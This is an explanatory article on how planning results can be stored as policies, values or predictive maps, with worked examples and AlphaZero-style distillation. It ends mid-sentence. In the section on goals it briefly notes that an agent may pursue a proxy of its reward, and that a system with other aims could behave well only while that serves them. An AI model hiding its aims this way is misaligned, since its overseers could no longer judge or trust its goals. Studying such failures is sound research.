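# Distilling planning into policies, values or predictive maps

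## Planning, and the three things that can be stored from it

Planning means using a model of how the world responds to work out the consequences of possible actions before choosing one. A chess program plans when it plays out candidate moves and replies on an internal board, and a driver plans when she compares two routes in her head. Computer scientists often call this search. An agent (a program, an animal or a person) can store the results and act on them later without planning again. It can store a policy (which action to take in each situation), a value function (how good each situation is) or a predictive map (which situations to expect later).

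A stored policy, stored values and a predictive map can all produce the same behaviour while nothing changes. Their behaviour diverges when the payoffs, the layout of the world or the task changes after planning, because each reflects different facts about the old circumstances. For example, an agent that stored only "turn left here" has no record of what lay to the left. The choice of what to store therefore bears on the harder question of where in an agent its goal is, which researchers ask about both rats and trained neural networks.

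### Why keep the results at all

Search takes time at every choice. An agent that has ten actions available at each step and looks six steps ahead faces a million action sequences. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, point out that the number of runs needed to estimate values by brute simulation grows exponentially with the length of the runs. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook on learning to act from reward, use the term "decision-time planning" for search at the moment of choice, and note that the agent typically throws the computed values away after each move. That is tolerable in chess, where a program may have minutes per move and will probably not see the same position again soon. A robot that has to react at once is better off planning in advance and looking the answer up.

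In one of the book's practice problems, a simulated car has to round a bend and cross a finish line as fast as it can. The car can be in 9,115 states, and a planner that swept through all of them needed 252,784 updates before the values settled. Once those values are stored, the car can choose each move by comparing a few numbers instead of planning again.

An agent that relies on stored answers is less flexible than one that plans, because it can only look up what it worked out beforehand. With a model and enough time, as Carvalho and colleagues put it, an agent can work out almost anything about the future. Many agents use both stored answers and planning. TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, had a learned value function and still searched a few steps ahead before each move. Searching deeper improved its moves but took longer.

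### The parts of a decision problem

Sutton and Barto's recycling robot, which runs on a battery and collects empty cans in an office, illustrates most of the vocabulary.

A *state* is the situation on which the choice depends. The robot has two, battery high and battery low. An *action* is one of the options open in a state. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go back and recharge. A *reward* is a number the robot receives after each step, here +1 for each can and −3 whenever the battery dies and someone has to rescue the robot. The *transition model*, P(s′|s,a), gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. A search that starts on a low battery might leave it low with probability 0.7 and drain it completely with probability 0.3. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards.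 With γ = 0.9, a can counts 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later.

A *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a policy might be to search when the battery is high, and when it is low, to recharge 90% of the time and wait the other 10%. An agent that stores a policy stores these probabilities but not the reasons for them.

The textbook's example for values is golf, with a reward of −1 per stroke. The *state value* V(s) is the total future reward the agent should expect from state s if it follows a given policy, so in golf it is minus the number of strokes left. The tee has a value of −6 for a player who uses only the putter. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the total future reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Hitting the driver from the tee and then using the best club for each stroke has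 a value of −3, because it takes two drives and a putt to finish the hole.

The *Bellman equation* ties the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

Here r(s,a) is the expected immediate reward. A state's value is the reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the agent might take and their possible outcomes. Sutton and Barto check this on a five-by-five grid where an agent moves at random and γ is 0.9. The centre square gives no reward, and its four neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7. Their average is 0.75, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 0.675, which rounds to the centre square's value of 0.7. Replacing the average over actions with a maximum gives the equation for the best possible policy. Value iteration, a classic planning method, applies that version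 to every state repeatedly until the values stop changing.

To act on state values (V) alone, an agent must use a model to look one step ahead and see which action leads to the best next state. With action values (Q), it needs no model and just picks the action with the highest value. Sutton and Barto describe Q as a cache of the results of all those one-step searches. A stored policy gives the action directly, so the agent doesn't have to compare values.

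### The predictive map

A value combines into a single number the reward in each later state and how likely the agent is to get there and when. A predictive map keeps only the likelihood and timing. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced this map as the successor representation and illustrated it with a navigation task.

To build one, fix a policy. Averaging the transition model over the actions that this policy takes gives a square table P, with a row and a column for every state, whose entry P(s,s′) is the probability of being in s′ one step after s. Multiplying the table by itself gives P², the probabilities two steps ahead, and so on. The successor representation M adds up all these forecasts and discounts the later ones:

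M = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

The identity matrix I counts the starting state as one visit. The sum equals an inverse for the same reason that 1 + x + x² + … equals 1/(1 − x) when |x| < 1. Multiplying the series by I − γP cancels every term except I, and the tail vanishes because the discount factor γ is below 1. The entry M(s,s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ after starting in s, with later visits counting for less. If a robot following the policy leaves a desk and passes a charging dock exactly once, two steps later, the entry for that pair is γ² = 0.81 when γ = 0.9.

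Now let r be the list of average immediate rewards, one per state, under the same policy. The expected reward after t steps is Pᵗr, so the total is

V = r + γPr + γ²P²r + … = Mr

The Bellman equation gives the same answer. For a fixed policy, it is V = r + γPV, and solving for V gives V = (I − γP)⁻¹r.

The reward r is stored separately from the predictive map M. When a reward changes, an agent that has stored both can update its values by overwriting one entry of r and multiplying M by r again, while an agent that had stored only the values V would have to relearn them. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) highlights that linear operations alone recover the values for any reward.

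M depends on P, which depends on the policy, so after a reward change Mr gives correct values for the old policy. Choosing the action with the highest value in each state then gives a policy at least as good as the old one, though it may not be the best available. If a corridor closes, P changes, and no change to r can represent that. Carvalho and colleagues describe the map as a compilation of the transition table that discards the individual transitions. M also needs a lot of storage because it has one entry for every pair of states, which would be about 83 million numbers for the racing car. Successor features need less storage because they predict features of states, such as "near a wall", instead of the states themselves.

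Notation varies between papers. Carvalho and colleagues start counting at the next state, which gives P(I − γP)⁻¹, and they assign rewards to arriving in a state, so multiplying the matrix by the rewards still gives V. Dayan's original had no discount factor, according to the reading notes *dayan1993*. It used (I − Q)⁻¹, where Q is the transition matrix, in a setting where the agent eventually reaches an absorbing state that it cannot leave.

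### Who taught the store

Distillation here means training a fast store, usually a neural network, on the results of slower planning, so that the agent can act without planning. An agent can also learn the same quantities directly from experience through temporal-difference learning, which needs no model of the world. After each step, the agent compares what happened with what it had predicted and moves the stored number slightly towards the outcome.

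*Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a draft chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, shows how closely planning resembles learning. It defines planning as any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy. Its example agent, Dyna-Q, keeps a table of action values and a simple learned model. After each real step, the agent updates the table, then draws some imaginary steps from the model and updates the table again by the same rule. In a maze with 47 states, an agent that took no imaginary steps needed about 25 runs to reach near-optimal performance. An agent that took five imaginary steps per real one needed about five runs, and one that took fifty needed about three. All three agents filled in the same kind of table, and given enough practice and an accurate model, the tables should agree, so nobody could tell from the finished values which entries came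 from the maze and which from the model.

The same holds for the predictive map, M. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) describe three ways to obtain it. The agent can learn M by temporal differences as it moves around, update it offline by replaying remembered steps, or learn the one-step table P and compute M from it by matrix inversion. In their version of the third method, the agent recomputes M before every decision, so this method counts as planning. If the agent stored M and reused it instead, M would be a distilled map. An agent can also learn different quantities from different sources. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learns its move probabilities from its own search and its value estimates from the results of games.

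It still matters whether a store was learned from a planner, for two reasons. First, a distilled store inherits any errors in the planner's model, unlike one learned directly. Second, the agent may still be using the planner. If it adapts to a change while its search is running, the search may be responsible, so an experimenter has to switch the search off to find out what the store can do alone.

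### Change something, retrain nothing

To tell which kind of store an agent has, an experimenter first lets it learn, then changes a reward, a transition or the goal. The agent finds out about the change only where it happens, away from the choice it affects. The experimenter then returns the agent to that choice, with no further training, and observes what it does on the first try. Edward Tolman ran rats through mazes this way long before reinforcement learning existed, and Russek and colleagues rebuilt two of his designs as computer simulations.

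In the latent-learning version, the agent explores an empty maze at random. The experimenter then repeatedly places it on a square with a reward, never letting it walk there from elsewhere. In the detour version, the agent knows the way to a reward. The experimenter blocks the passage and places the agent next to the barrier until it learns that the way is shut. Russek and colleagues found that an agent with plain stored values failed both tests, even with one step of look-ahead. An agent with a learned predictive map took the shortest path to the new reward, but in the detour version it headed straight for the barrier. A full planner handles both. Russek and colleagues stress that these differences are categorical. In their simulations, no setting of the learning rate or any other parameter enabled an agent to succeed if it hadn't stored the needed information.

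Machine-learning researchers use a looser version of this test. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) changes a reward in one small region, lets the agent train there, and then measures how much more training the agent needs across the whole environment. A follow-up, *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), argues that only a score of zero is informative, because almost any learning method improves once it can sample the whole environment again. The test should check whether behaviour far from the change has shifted before this wider training.

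Passing the reward test does not show that the agent planned, since an agent with M and r can pass by multiplying them. A failure can have several causes, such as the agent not knowing about the change. In another of the textbook draft's mazes, a shortcut opened after 3,000 steps, and Dyna-Q never found it because its outdated model gave it no reason to look. In *Hierarchical Action Control*, Balleine and Dezfouli (2019) similarly complain that animal researchers often take insensitivity to a change as proof of habit. An animal that is confused, or that has forgotten which action earns which food, would behave the same way.

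### What counts as a goal

The standard account of goals in reinforcement learning is Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis, which identifies goals and purposes with maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. Sutton and Barto place the reward outside the agent, as part of the environment that sets the task. This account works for describing what the designers wanted, but it is less useful for describing a finished agent, which may no longer receive any reward and may have learned to pursue something that only correlated with reward during training.

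A behavioural definition suits the finished agent better. The agent's goal is what its behaviour steers towards, and we can test this by changing a candidate goal and seeing whether the behaviour follows. If a robot that seems to be after cans keeps driving to the kitchen once the cans have been moved to the hall, then cans were not its goal, or not the whole of it. Balleine and Dezfouli report that psychologists have used a similar definition for about twenty years. They call an action goal-directed if it is sensitive to changes both in its causal link to its consequences and in the value of those consequences. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a related formal definition for artificial agents, in which an agent intended an outcome if it would have behaved differently had that outcome been guaranteed whatever it did.

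There are objections to inferring intent or goals from behaviour. *The Reasons that Agents Act* concedes that its behavioural criterion may ascribe intent to a very broad range of systems, including anything that adapts when someone intervenes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, and that a system with other aims could behave well for as long as doing so serves those aims. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that any behavioural measure depends on prior assumptions about what goals and agents are. It also argues that looking inside the agent doesn't avoid this problem, because someone still has to decide what the internal states mean.

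The last objection is right up to a point, so in practice a finding about a goal always depends on which candidate goals somebody thought to test. If the cans have never left the kitchen, the robot's behaviour fits "find cans" and "go to the kitchen" equally well.

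## A worked example: one decision tree, three stores and three changes

A tree with seven states is small enough that we can check by hand what each kind of store can and can't do. The agent starts in state 1 and moves to state 2 or state 3. From state 2 it moves to outcome 4, with a reward of 0, or outcome 5, with a reward of 10. From state 3 it moves to outcome 6, with a reward of 20, or outcome 7, with a reward of 5. Only the outcomes give a reward, moves are deterministic, and there is no discounting (γ = 1), so the value of a route is the reward at its end.

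To plan, the agent works backwards. The better exit from state 2 is outcome 5, so V(2) = max(0, 10) = 10. The better exit from state 3 is outcome 6, so V(3) = max(20, 5) = 20. The agent should therefore go to state 3 and then to outcome 6.

If it keeps a policy, it stores three moves: from 1 go to 3, from 2 go to 5, from 3 go to 6. If it keeps action values, it stores two numbers for the choice at state 1, Q(1, go to 2) = 10 and Q(1, go to 3) = 20, and a further pair for each of states 2 and 3. If it keeps a predictive map, it stores expected visits. Carvalho and colleagues describe a version with a row for each action in each state, instead of one row per state, and its rows for state 1 are:

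| Choice at state 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Outcome 4 | Outcome 5 | Outcome 6 | Outcome 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying each row by the separate list of rewards gives 1 × 10 = 10 for state 2 and 1 × 20 = 20 for state 3, the same values as before. All three stores send the agent to state 3.

### Three changes

Now tell the agent about one change at a time, starting from the original tree each time, and retrain nothing.

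(a) Outcome 6 falls from 20 to 2. State 3 is now worth max(2, 5) = 5 and state 2 is still worth 10.

(b) Outcome 4 rises from 0 to 40. State 2 is now worth max(40, 10) = 40 and state 3 is still worth 20.

(c) The exits of states 2 and 3 swap. State 2 now leads to outcomes 6 and 7 and is worth 20, while state 3 leads to outcomes 4 and 5 and is worth 10.

State 2 is the right choice after each of the three changes. Psychologists have tested people on changes like these, and call change (a) reward revaluation, change (b) policy revaluation and change (c) transition revaluation.

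The stored policy still sends the agent from state 1 to state 3, so it fails after all three changes. The stored values fail too. After change (a), the agent can correct the value right next to the change, lowering Q(3, go to 6) from 20 to 2. But without a model or further experience, it can't carry that correction back to state 1, where it still compares 10 with 20 and goes to state 3. The same comparison misleads it after (b) and (c).

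The agent with the map does better on change (a). It overwrites the worth of outcome 6 in its list and multiplies again, which gives 10 for state 2 and 1 × 2 = 2 for state 3, so it correctly goes to state 2. After change (b) it gets 0 × 40 + 1 × 10 = 10 for state 2 and 20 for state 3, and wrongly goes to state 3. After change (c) no outcome's worth has changed, so it gets 10 and 20 again and makes the same mistake.

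The map passes (a) partly because of the rewards chosen for this example. It gives state 3 a value of 2, but the true value is 5, because an agent that got there would now take outcome 7 instead. Carvalho and colleagues call such values a good first guess, to be improved once the policy is updated. The error doesn't change the choice here because 2 and 5 are both below state 2's value of 10. If outcome 5 had been worth 4 from the start, the map would have valued state 2 at 4 and state 3 at 2, and the agent would have gone to state 2 even though state 3 was worth 5.

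### Why the map depends on the policy it was learned under

The trouble with change (b) is that the 40 is multiplied by zero. Under the old policy, an agent in state 2 never went to outcome 4, so the map contains no visits there and a new reward at outcome 4 adds nothing to the computed value. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) give the same explanation in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* for why agents of this type miss new rewards in places they rarely visited.

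The same agent would choose correctly if it started in state 2. The rows for that state are trivial (going to 4 means one visit to 4, and going to 5 means one visit to 5), so it would compare 40 with 10 and take the 40. At state 1, though, it values state 2 as if it would still pick outcome 5 there. Piray and Daw (2021), in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, consider the central difficulty of planning to be that the best choice now depends on the best choice at the next step, which depends on the one after that. A map under a fixed policy avoids this difficulty by holding all the later choices constant. Holding them constant turns the calculation into a simple multiplication, but it also makes the answer wrong when a later choice ought to change.

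The size of the map's error depends on how the agent behaved while learning it. Suppose that during training the agent took the worse exit from each of states 2 and 3 a fraction ε of the time. After change (b), its map gives state 2 a value of 10(1 − ε) + 40ε = 10 + 30ε, and state 3 a value of 20(1 − ε) + 5ε = 20 − 15ε. State 2 has the higher value once ε is above 2/9, or about 22%, so an agent that took the worse exits more often than that would choose correctly after the change, even though an agent that always took the better exits would not.

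At ε = 0.5 the agent has learned its map by choosing at random. In the original tree, that map values state 2 at 5 and state 3 at 12.5, so the agent still correctly goes to state 3. The values are 5 and 3.5 after (a), and 25 and 12.5 after (b), so the agent chooses correctly after both changes. Musial and colleagues conclude that people probably use something close to a random-policy map. However, this map doesn't work for every change. If outcome 5 rises from 10 to 22 instead of change (b), state 2 is worth 22 and state 3 is worth 20. The random-policy map values state 2 at only 11, the average of 22 and the 0 at outcome 4, and state 3 at 12.5, so the agent wrongly goes to state 3. With the map learned under the best policy, it would choose correctly. Piray and Daw point out that for any fixed policy, it is easy to construct a problem where its map fails, which is one reason some agents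 keep several maps and choose among them.

The map fails under change (c) for a different reason. It includes the old exits, so the agent has to rebuild it. Even that may not be enough, because the rebuilt map can still be based on the old policy. Before the swap, the exits of state 2 were left (to 4) and right (to 5), and those of state 3 were left (to 6) and right (to 7). The old policy goes right in state 2 and left in state 3. After the swap, those moves lead to outcome 7, worth 5, and outcome 4, worth 0. The rebuilt map therefore gives 5 for state 2 and 0 for state 3, and the agent goes to state 2. This is the right choice, but the true values are 20 and 10, so the agent was right by luck. If outcome 7 had been worth −1, the map would have given −1 and 0, and the agent would have wrongly gone to state 3. Piray and Daw make the same point about their own method for correcting a map when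 a barrier appears: updating the successor representation for the new layout doesn't by itself produce the right plan.

Two methods get around this and still keep a map of some kind. In one, Russek and colleagues let an agent replay remembered steps between decisions, assuming at each step the action that was best under the current rewards instead of the one it had actually taken. In the tree, replaying the move from 1 to 2 after change (b) shifts the 1 in the top row of the map from outcome 5 to outcome 4, and the agent then gets 40 against 20. In their simulated maze, the agent drew 10,000 such samples after the change, and its choices matched those of a full planner. With too few samples, it still followed reward changes like (a) but failed the other two. Replay is still retraining, even though the agent takes no new steps in the environment, so it doesn't count as a pass for the stored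 map.

Piray and Daw's own proposal changes the arithmetic instead. Their agent stores a map under a fixed default policy, such as choosing at random. It then averages the exponentials of the rewards and takes the logarithm. Large rewards dominate this average, so the result is close to the maximum. After change (b), the value of state 2 is ln(½e⁴⁰ + ½e¹⁰) ≈ 39.3 and that of state 3 is ln(½e²⁰ + ½e⁵) ≈ 19.3. If outcome 5 rises to 22 instead, the values are 21.3 and 19.3. In both cases the better state has the higher value, with no change to the map. Each value is about 0.7, or ln 2, below the true one, because the method subtracts a penalty for always taking one exit rather than choosing at random.

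Piray and Daw tested this method on trees seven levels deep with random costs, and on average it came close to the lowest-cost route. However, the agent must still correct the map after a change like (c), and the method can fail when outcomes depend on chance. In one of their examples, both actions in one state lead to +10 or −10 with equal probability, so the state is worth 0 on average. The method first solves the problem as if the agent could choose the outcome, so it prefers that state to one with a higher expected value.

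The ones and zeros in the tree's map also come from perfect planning. Musial and colleagues simulated agents that learned their maps by trial and error in a task with ten states. Many had not settled on the best route by the end of training. Those that had showed the expected pattern of passes and failures only when they discounted the future steeply. With weak discounting, they failed every kind of change, including the reward changes that a map should handle. A failure on (a) therefore doesn't prove that an agent has no map.

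### How much search repairs the damage

An agent that searches two steps ahead looks at all four outcomes and needs no stored values, only a model that includes the change. It compares max(0, 10) = 10 with max(2, 5) = 5 after change (a), max(40, 10) = 40 with max(20, 5) = 20 after (b), and max(20, 5) = 20 with max(0, 10) = 10 after (c). It goes to state 2 in all three cases.

With only one step of search, the agent compares V(2) = 10 with V(3) = 20, both of which date from before the change. It goes to state 3 in all three cases, and fails as the one-step look-ahead agent did in the mazes that Russek and colleagues simulated.

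In his lecture slides on planning, Josiah Hanna of the University of Wisconsin–Madison gives the usual reason for searching deeper, which is that the model is accurate and the stored values are not. A deeper search relies less on those values, but it avoids them entirely only if it reaches the end of the tree, as a two-step search does here. If the tree had another layer of choices below the outcomes, a two-step search would depend on old values again.

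If an agent retrains only the values of states 2 and 3 and leaves everything at state 1 alone, V(2) and V(3) become 10 and 5 after change (a), 40 and 20 after (b), and 20 and 10 after (c). One step of search then finds the right move after each change. An agent that acted directly on its stored Q(1, go to 2) and Q(1, go to 3) would still go to state 3, because those two values haven't changed.

If a real agent taking such a test had a chance to relearn the values just below the choice, a pass shows only that it looked one step ahead.

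| What the agent uses at state 1 | (a) Outcome 6 falls to 2 | (b) Outcome 4 rises to 40 | (c) Exits swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored policy | go to 3: wrong | go to 3: wrong | go to 3: wrong |
| Stored action values | 10 v 20: wrong | 10 v 20: wrong | 10 v 20: wrong |
| Map learned under the best policy | 10 v 2: right | 10 v 20: wrong | 10 v 20: wrong |
| Map learned under random choices | 5 v 3.5: right | 25 v 12.5: right | 5 v 12.5: wrong |
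| One step of search, old V(2) and V(3) | 10 v 20: wrong | 10 v 20: wrong | 10 v 20: wrong |
| One step of search, retrained V(2) and V(3) | 10 v 5: right | 40 v 20: right | 20 v 10: right |
| Two steps of search | 10 v 5: right | 40 v 20: right | 20 v 10: right |

*Each pair gives the agent's value for going to state 2, then for going to state 3.*

### What a policy loses that values keep

The stored policy and the stored values have identical records in the table, but they don't contain the same information. A fair comparison needs a policy that keeps some information about the values. The softmax rule provides one by making the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q/τ). The temperature τ sets how random the choices are, and a high τ makes the actions nearly equally likely.

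At τ = 10, the weights at state 1 are e¹ ≈ 2.72 for going to state 2 and e² ≈ 7.39 for going to state 3, so the agent goes to state 2 27% of the time and to state 3 73% of the time. Dividing one probability by the other cancels everything they have in common and leaves

ln [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = [Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)] / τ

Here the logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, and multiplying it by the temperature τ gives a difference of 10. Someone who knows τ can use the probabilities to work out that state 3 is better by 10, but not that the two values are 10 and 20.

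Add 100 to every reward, for instance, so that the outcomes pay 100, 110, 120 and 105. The action values at state 1 become 110 and 120, and the probabilities are still 27% and 73%. The size of the constant doesn't matter, and McGill University's *Gradient-Bandit Algorithms* (2023) illustrates the same rule by adding 1,000 to every action's score. (It does matter that every route through the tree collects exactly one reward. If one route collected two, adding 100 to each would favour it.)

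The loss matters if, for example, someone offers the agent a sure 50 to leave the tree at state 1. An agent with stored values of 10 and 20 should accept, and one with 110 and 120 should refuse. An agent that stores only the probabilities 27% and 73% has no value to compare with the 50.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much information about the rewards each kind of store preserves. Someone who knows where each move leads and the discount factor can recover the average reward for every action in every state from a full table of action values. In the tree, where nothing is left to chance, that means every reward. A softmax policy determines less about the rewards, because it stays the same under what the paper calls potential shaping, in which the agent receives some amount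 on entering a state and gives it back on leaving. For example, subtracting 100 from the reward for entering state 2 and adding 100 to the reward for leaving by either exit changes no choice probability anywhere in the tree, though it raises the action values in state 2 from 0 and 10 to 100 and 110. Adding 100 to every outcome is a special case of potential shaping.

A policy that always takes the best action keeps even less information. "From 1 go to 3" is correct whether outcome 6 is worth 11 or 11,000. The randomness in a softmax policy preserves the size of the gap between the actions' values, because the agent makes a mistake less often when it would lose more value.

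Inferring that gap from the probabilities also requires an assumption about how the agent chooses. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that every attempt to infer rewards from behaviour needs such an assumption, and that the standard ones don't quite fit human data. A split of 27% to 73% could come from a difference of 10 at τ = 10, a difference of 1 at τ = 1, or an agent that doesn't follow the softmax rule.

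## AlphaZero: move probabilities copied from search, values learned from results

DeepMind's AlphaZero stores a policy and a value in the same neural network. Given a board position s, the network's policy head outputs a probability for every move, p(a|s), and its value head outputs a number v, which estimates the result of the game from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a separate copy for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, starting each from random weights and giving it only the rules. After four hours of training, the chess copy was stronger than Stockfish, the winner of the 2016 championship for chess engines.

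### One training cycle

AlphaZero trains by playing against itself, using Monte Carlo tree search before every move. The search builds a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. During training, each search ran 800 simulations, which took about 40 milliseconds in chess.

A simulation starts at the current position and works its way down the tree. At each position it takes the move with the highest score under a formula known as PUCT, which Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, write as

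Q(s,a) + c · p(a|s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here N(s,a) is the number of earlier simulations that took move a in position s, and Q(s,a) is the average evaluation of the positions those simulations reached. N(s) is the sum of N(s,a) over all moves in s, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus that is larger for moves with a high probability from the policy head and shrinks as a move is visited more often.

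When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it. The program stores the move probabilities for later visits and treats v as the outcome of the simulation. If the game is over at that position, the program uses the real score instead of v. It then passes the outcome back up the tree, including it in the average Q of every move on the path. The sign flips at each step, because a position worth 0.4 to one player is worth −0.4 to the other.

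Suppose White has two moves, A and B. The policy head gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%, but every position after A evaluates to 0.1 for White and every position after B to 0.3. Let c be 1, and let untried moves start with Q = 0. The first five simulations all go to A. At that point A scores 0.1 + 0.8 × √5/6 ≈ 0.40 and B scores 0.2 × √5 ≈ 0.45, so the sixth goes to B and returns the higher value of 0.3. After ten simulations A has six visits and B has four. B's share of visits rises to about 56% after 50 simulations and about 86% after 800.

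These shares are the search probabilities, π. In training, AlphaZero picks its move at random in proportion to them, and in matches it plays the most visited move. It also adds random noise to the policy head's probabilities at the start of each training search, so that it sometimes explores moves to which the network gave a low probability.

At the end of the game, the program applies the rules to the final position and gets the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It now has a training example for every position in the game, consisting of the position, the search probabilities π and the result z from the point of view of the player to move. It adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss

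(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) ln p(a|s)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term trains the value head. If v was 0.2 and White won, it comes to 0.8² = 0.64, and averaged over many games it is smallest when v equals the average result. The second term trains the policy head and is smallest when p equals π. In the example it starts at 1.42 and can fall to 0.40, when the network gives A 14% and B 86%. The updated network then guides the next searches. In chess, this went on for 44 million games.

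### Where the goal enters

The policy head is a distilled store in the strict sense, because its training target is a record of what the search did in each position. That target would have been different with fewer simulations. The value head instead learns from the game's result, which an observer could have recorded without access to the search.

Search still affects the value head indirectly, because both players used it to choose their moves. So v estimates how a game will go between two players who search, which may differ from how it would go if both chose moves directly from the policy head. MuZero, a later DeepMind program that learns its own model of the environment, trains its values on a mix of actual results and search output. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues describe MuZero's value target in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* as the rewards from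 the next few steps plus the value that a search computed at the end of them, so its learned values are partly distilled from search.

AlphaZero's only training signal about winning comes from the rules that score a finished game. The value head is trained directly to predict that score, z. The score affects the policy head indirectly, through the search that the policy head is trained to match. The search gives more visits to moves with a high Q, which is an average of the value head's estimates and the scores of any finished games in the tree.

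Suppose that after training, someone changes the rules so that the player who gets checkmated wins. The search would score any checkmate it reached in the new way at once. But p and v would both still reflect the old rules, so AlphaZero would play for the new goal only when the end of the game was close enough for the search to find it. (Researchers have run related tests on AlphaZero-style agents in altered mazes, and on MuZero with altered rewards.)

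Reversing the sign of v wouldn't fix this, because v describes games in which both players were trying to give checkmate, and they would play differently under the new rules. The predictive map in the decision tree had the same problem when the best later choice changed. The value v also contains less information than a predictive map. A certain draw and an even chance of winning or losing both have v = 0, so if a tournament started to punish draws, nobody could calculate the new values from the old ones. Some later engines avoid this second problem by estimating the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately.

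### Earlier programs that stored search as values

Arthur Samuel's checkers program distilled search into values decades before AlphaZero. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that the program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it in 8 to 10 hours of playing time. In rote learning, one of its two learning methods, the program saved positions with the scores its search had given them. When a later search ended at a saved position, the program used the saved score, which had the same effect as searching further ahead.

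The other method adjusted an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position by adding up weighted features of the board. *Bootstrapping from Game Tree Search* (Veness, Silver and colleagues, 2009) describes how the program moved its score for a position towards the value that a search found after each side had made one more move. The program reached the level of a human amateur. However, Samuel tied the evaluation to material advantage (who had more pieces) rather than to who went on to win, which Veness and colleagues consider a handicap. In positions where winning required giving up pieces, the program could favour the wrong moves even when its search and stored values agreed perfectly.

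Veness and colleagues trained a chess program, Meep, entirely by self-play, and scored final positions by the game's result. Meep's evaluation function had 1,812 features with random starting weights. They trained it on search results because a better evaluation makes later searches effectively deeper. If the evaluation comes to match a search D moves deep, then searching k moves ahead with it is as good as searching k + D moves ahead with the old evaluation.

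Meep's training differed from Samuel's in two other ways. Its target was the value of a search from the current position, so a mistake in the next two moves couldn't distort it. Meep also learned from every position in the search tree instead of only the one on the board. A search evaluates many odd positions that arise from bad moves, and an evaluation function trained only on positions from real games may misjudge them.

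In a tournament between versions of Meep, the untrained one had a rating of 250 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 300 to 500 points means winning about 85% to 95% of games. Training only on the position at the top of the tree raised this to 1362, and training on the whole tree raised it to 2157. Both trained versions used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips lines of play that can't affect the choice. A version trained on the whole tree with a slower search that skipped nothing reached 1807. On the Internet Chess Club, the best self-trained version played at the level of a weak master.

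Meep always searched when it played, so the ratings measure how much the stored values helped a search, not how well Meep would have played from the values alone.

### Copying search into a policy

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) distilled search into move probabilities instead. They called their method expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A neural network, the apprentice, learns to imitate a tree search, the expert. The network then guides the next searches, which makes them stronger and gives the network better moves to imitate.

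"Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search" compared two training targets for the apprentice network. One network learned only which move the search had chosen. The other learned the proportion of visits that each move received, as AlphaZero's policy head does. The two networks were about equally good at predicting the expert's move, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the one trained on visit proportions was stronger by 50 ± 13 Elo points. When two moves are nearly equally good, the search splits its visits between them, so training penalizes the network only slightly for confusing them. When one move is much better, it gets most of the visits, and the penalty for a mistake is larger. Visit counts, like softmax probabilities, therefore keep some information about the moves' values that the chosen move alone does not.

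After training on more data, this network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, although the search ran 10,000 simulations per move and the network ran none. A policy can therefore match the search it learned from, at least on a nine-by-nine Hex board when that search has no network guiding it. When the network was then used to guide the search, the guided search beat the unguided one in 97% of games. Doubling the number of simulations instead gave a win rate of only 56%.

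Anthony and colleagues also trained a value network on the results of games that the apprentice played against itself without search. Training it on the expert's games would have required more than 100,000 independent samples, and they couldn't play that many games. Their network therefore estimated the results of the apprentice's games, unlike AlphaZero's, which estimates the results of games played with search.

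AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, was an independent version of the same idea, and it did use the games played by the search expert. Anthony and colleagues estimated that its training used about 100,000 times as much computation as theirs. DeepMind (2017) described the program as its own teacher. It started from random play, without human games, and won 100 games to 0 against an earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion.

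### What the visit counts mean

It isn't obvious that visit counts should make a good training target. They are a by-product of a formula that DeepMind's engineers designed by hand to decide where to search next. Grill and colleagues showed that they approximate the solution to a well-defined problem, which is to find the probabilities y that maximize

Σₐ y(a) Q(s,a) − λ Σₐ p(a|s) ln [p(a|s) / y(a)]

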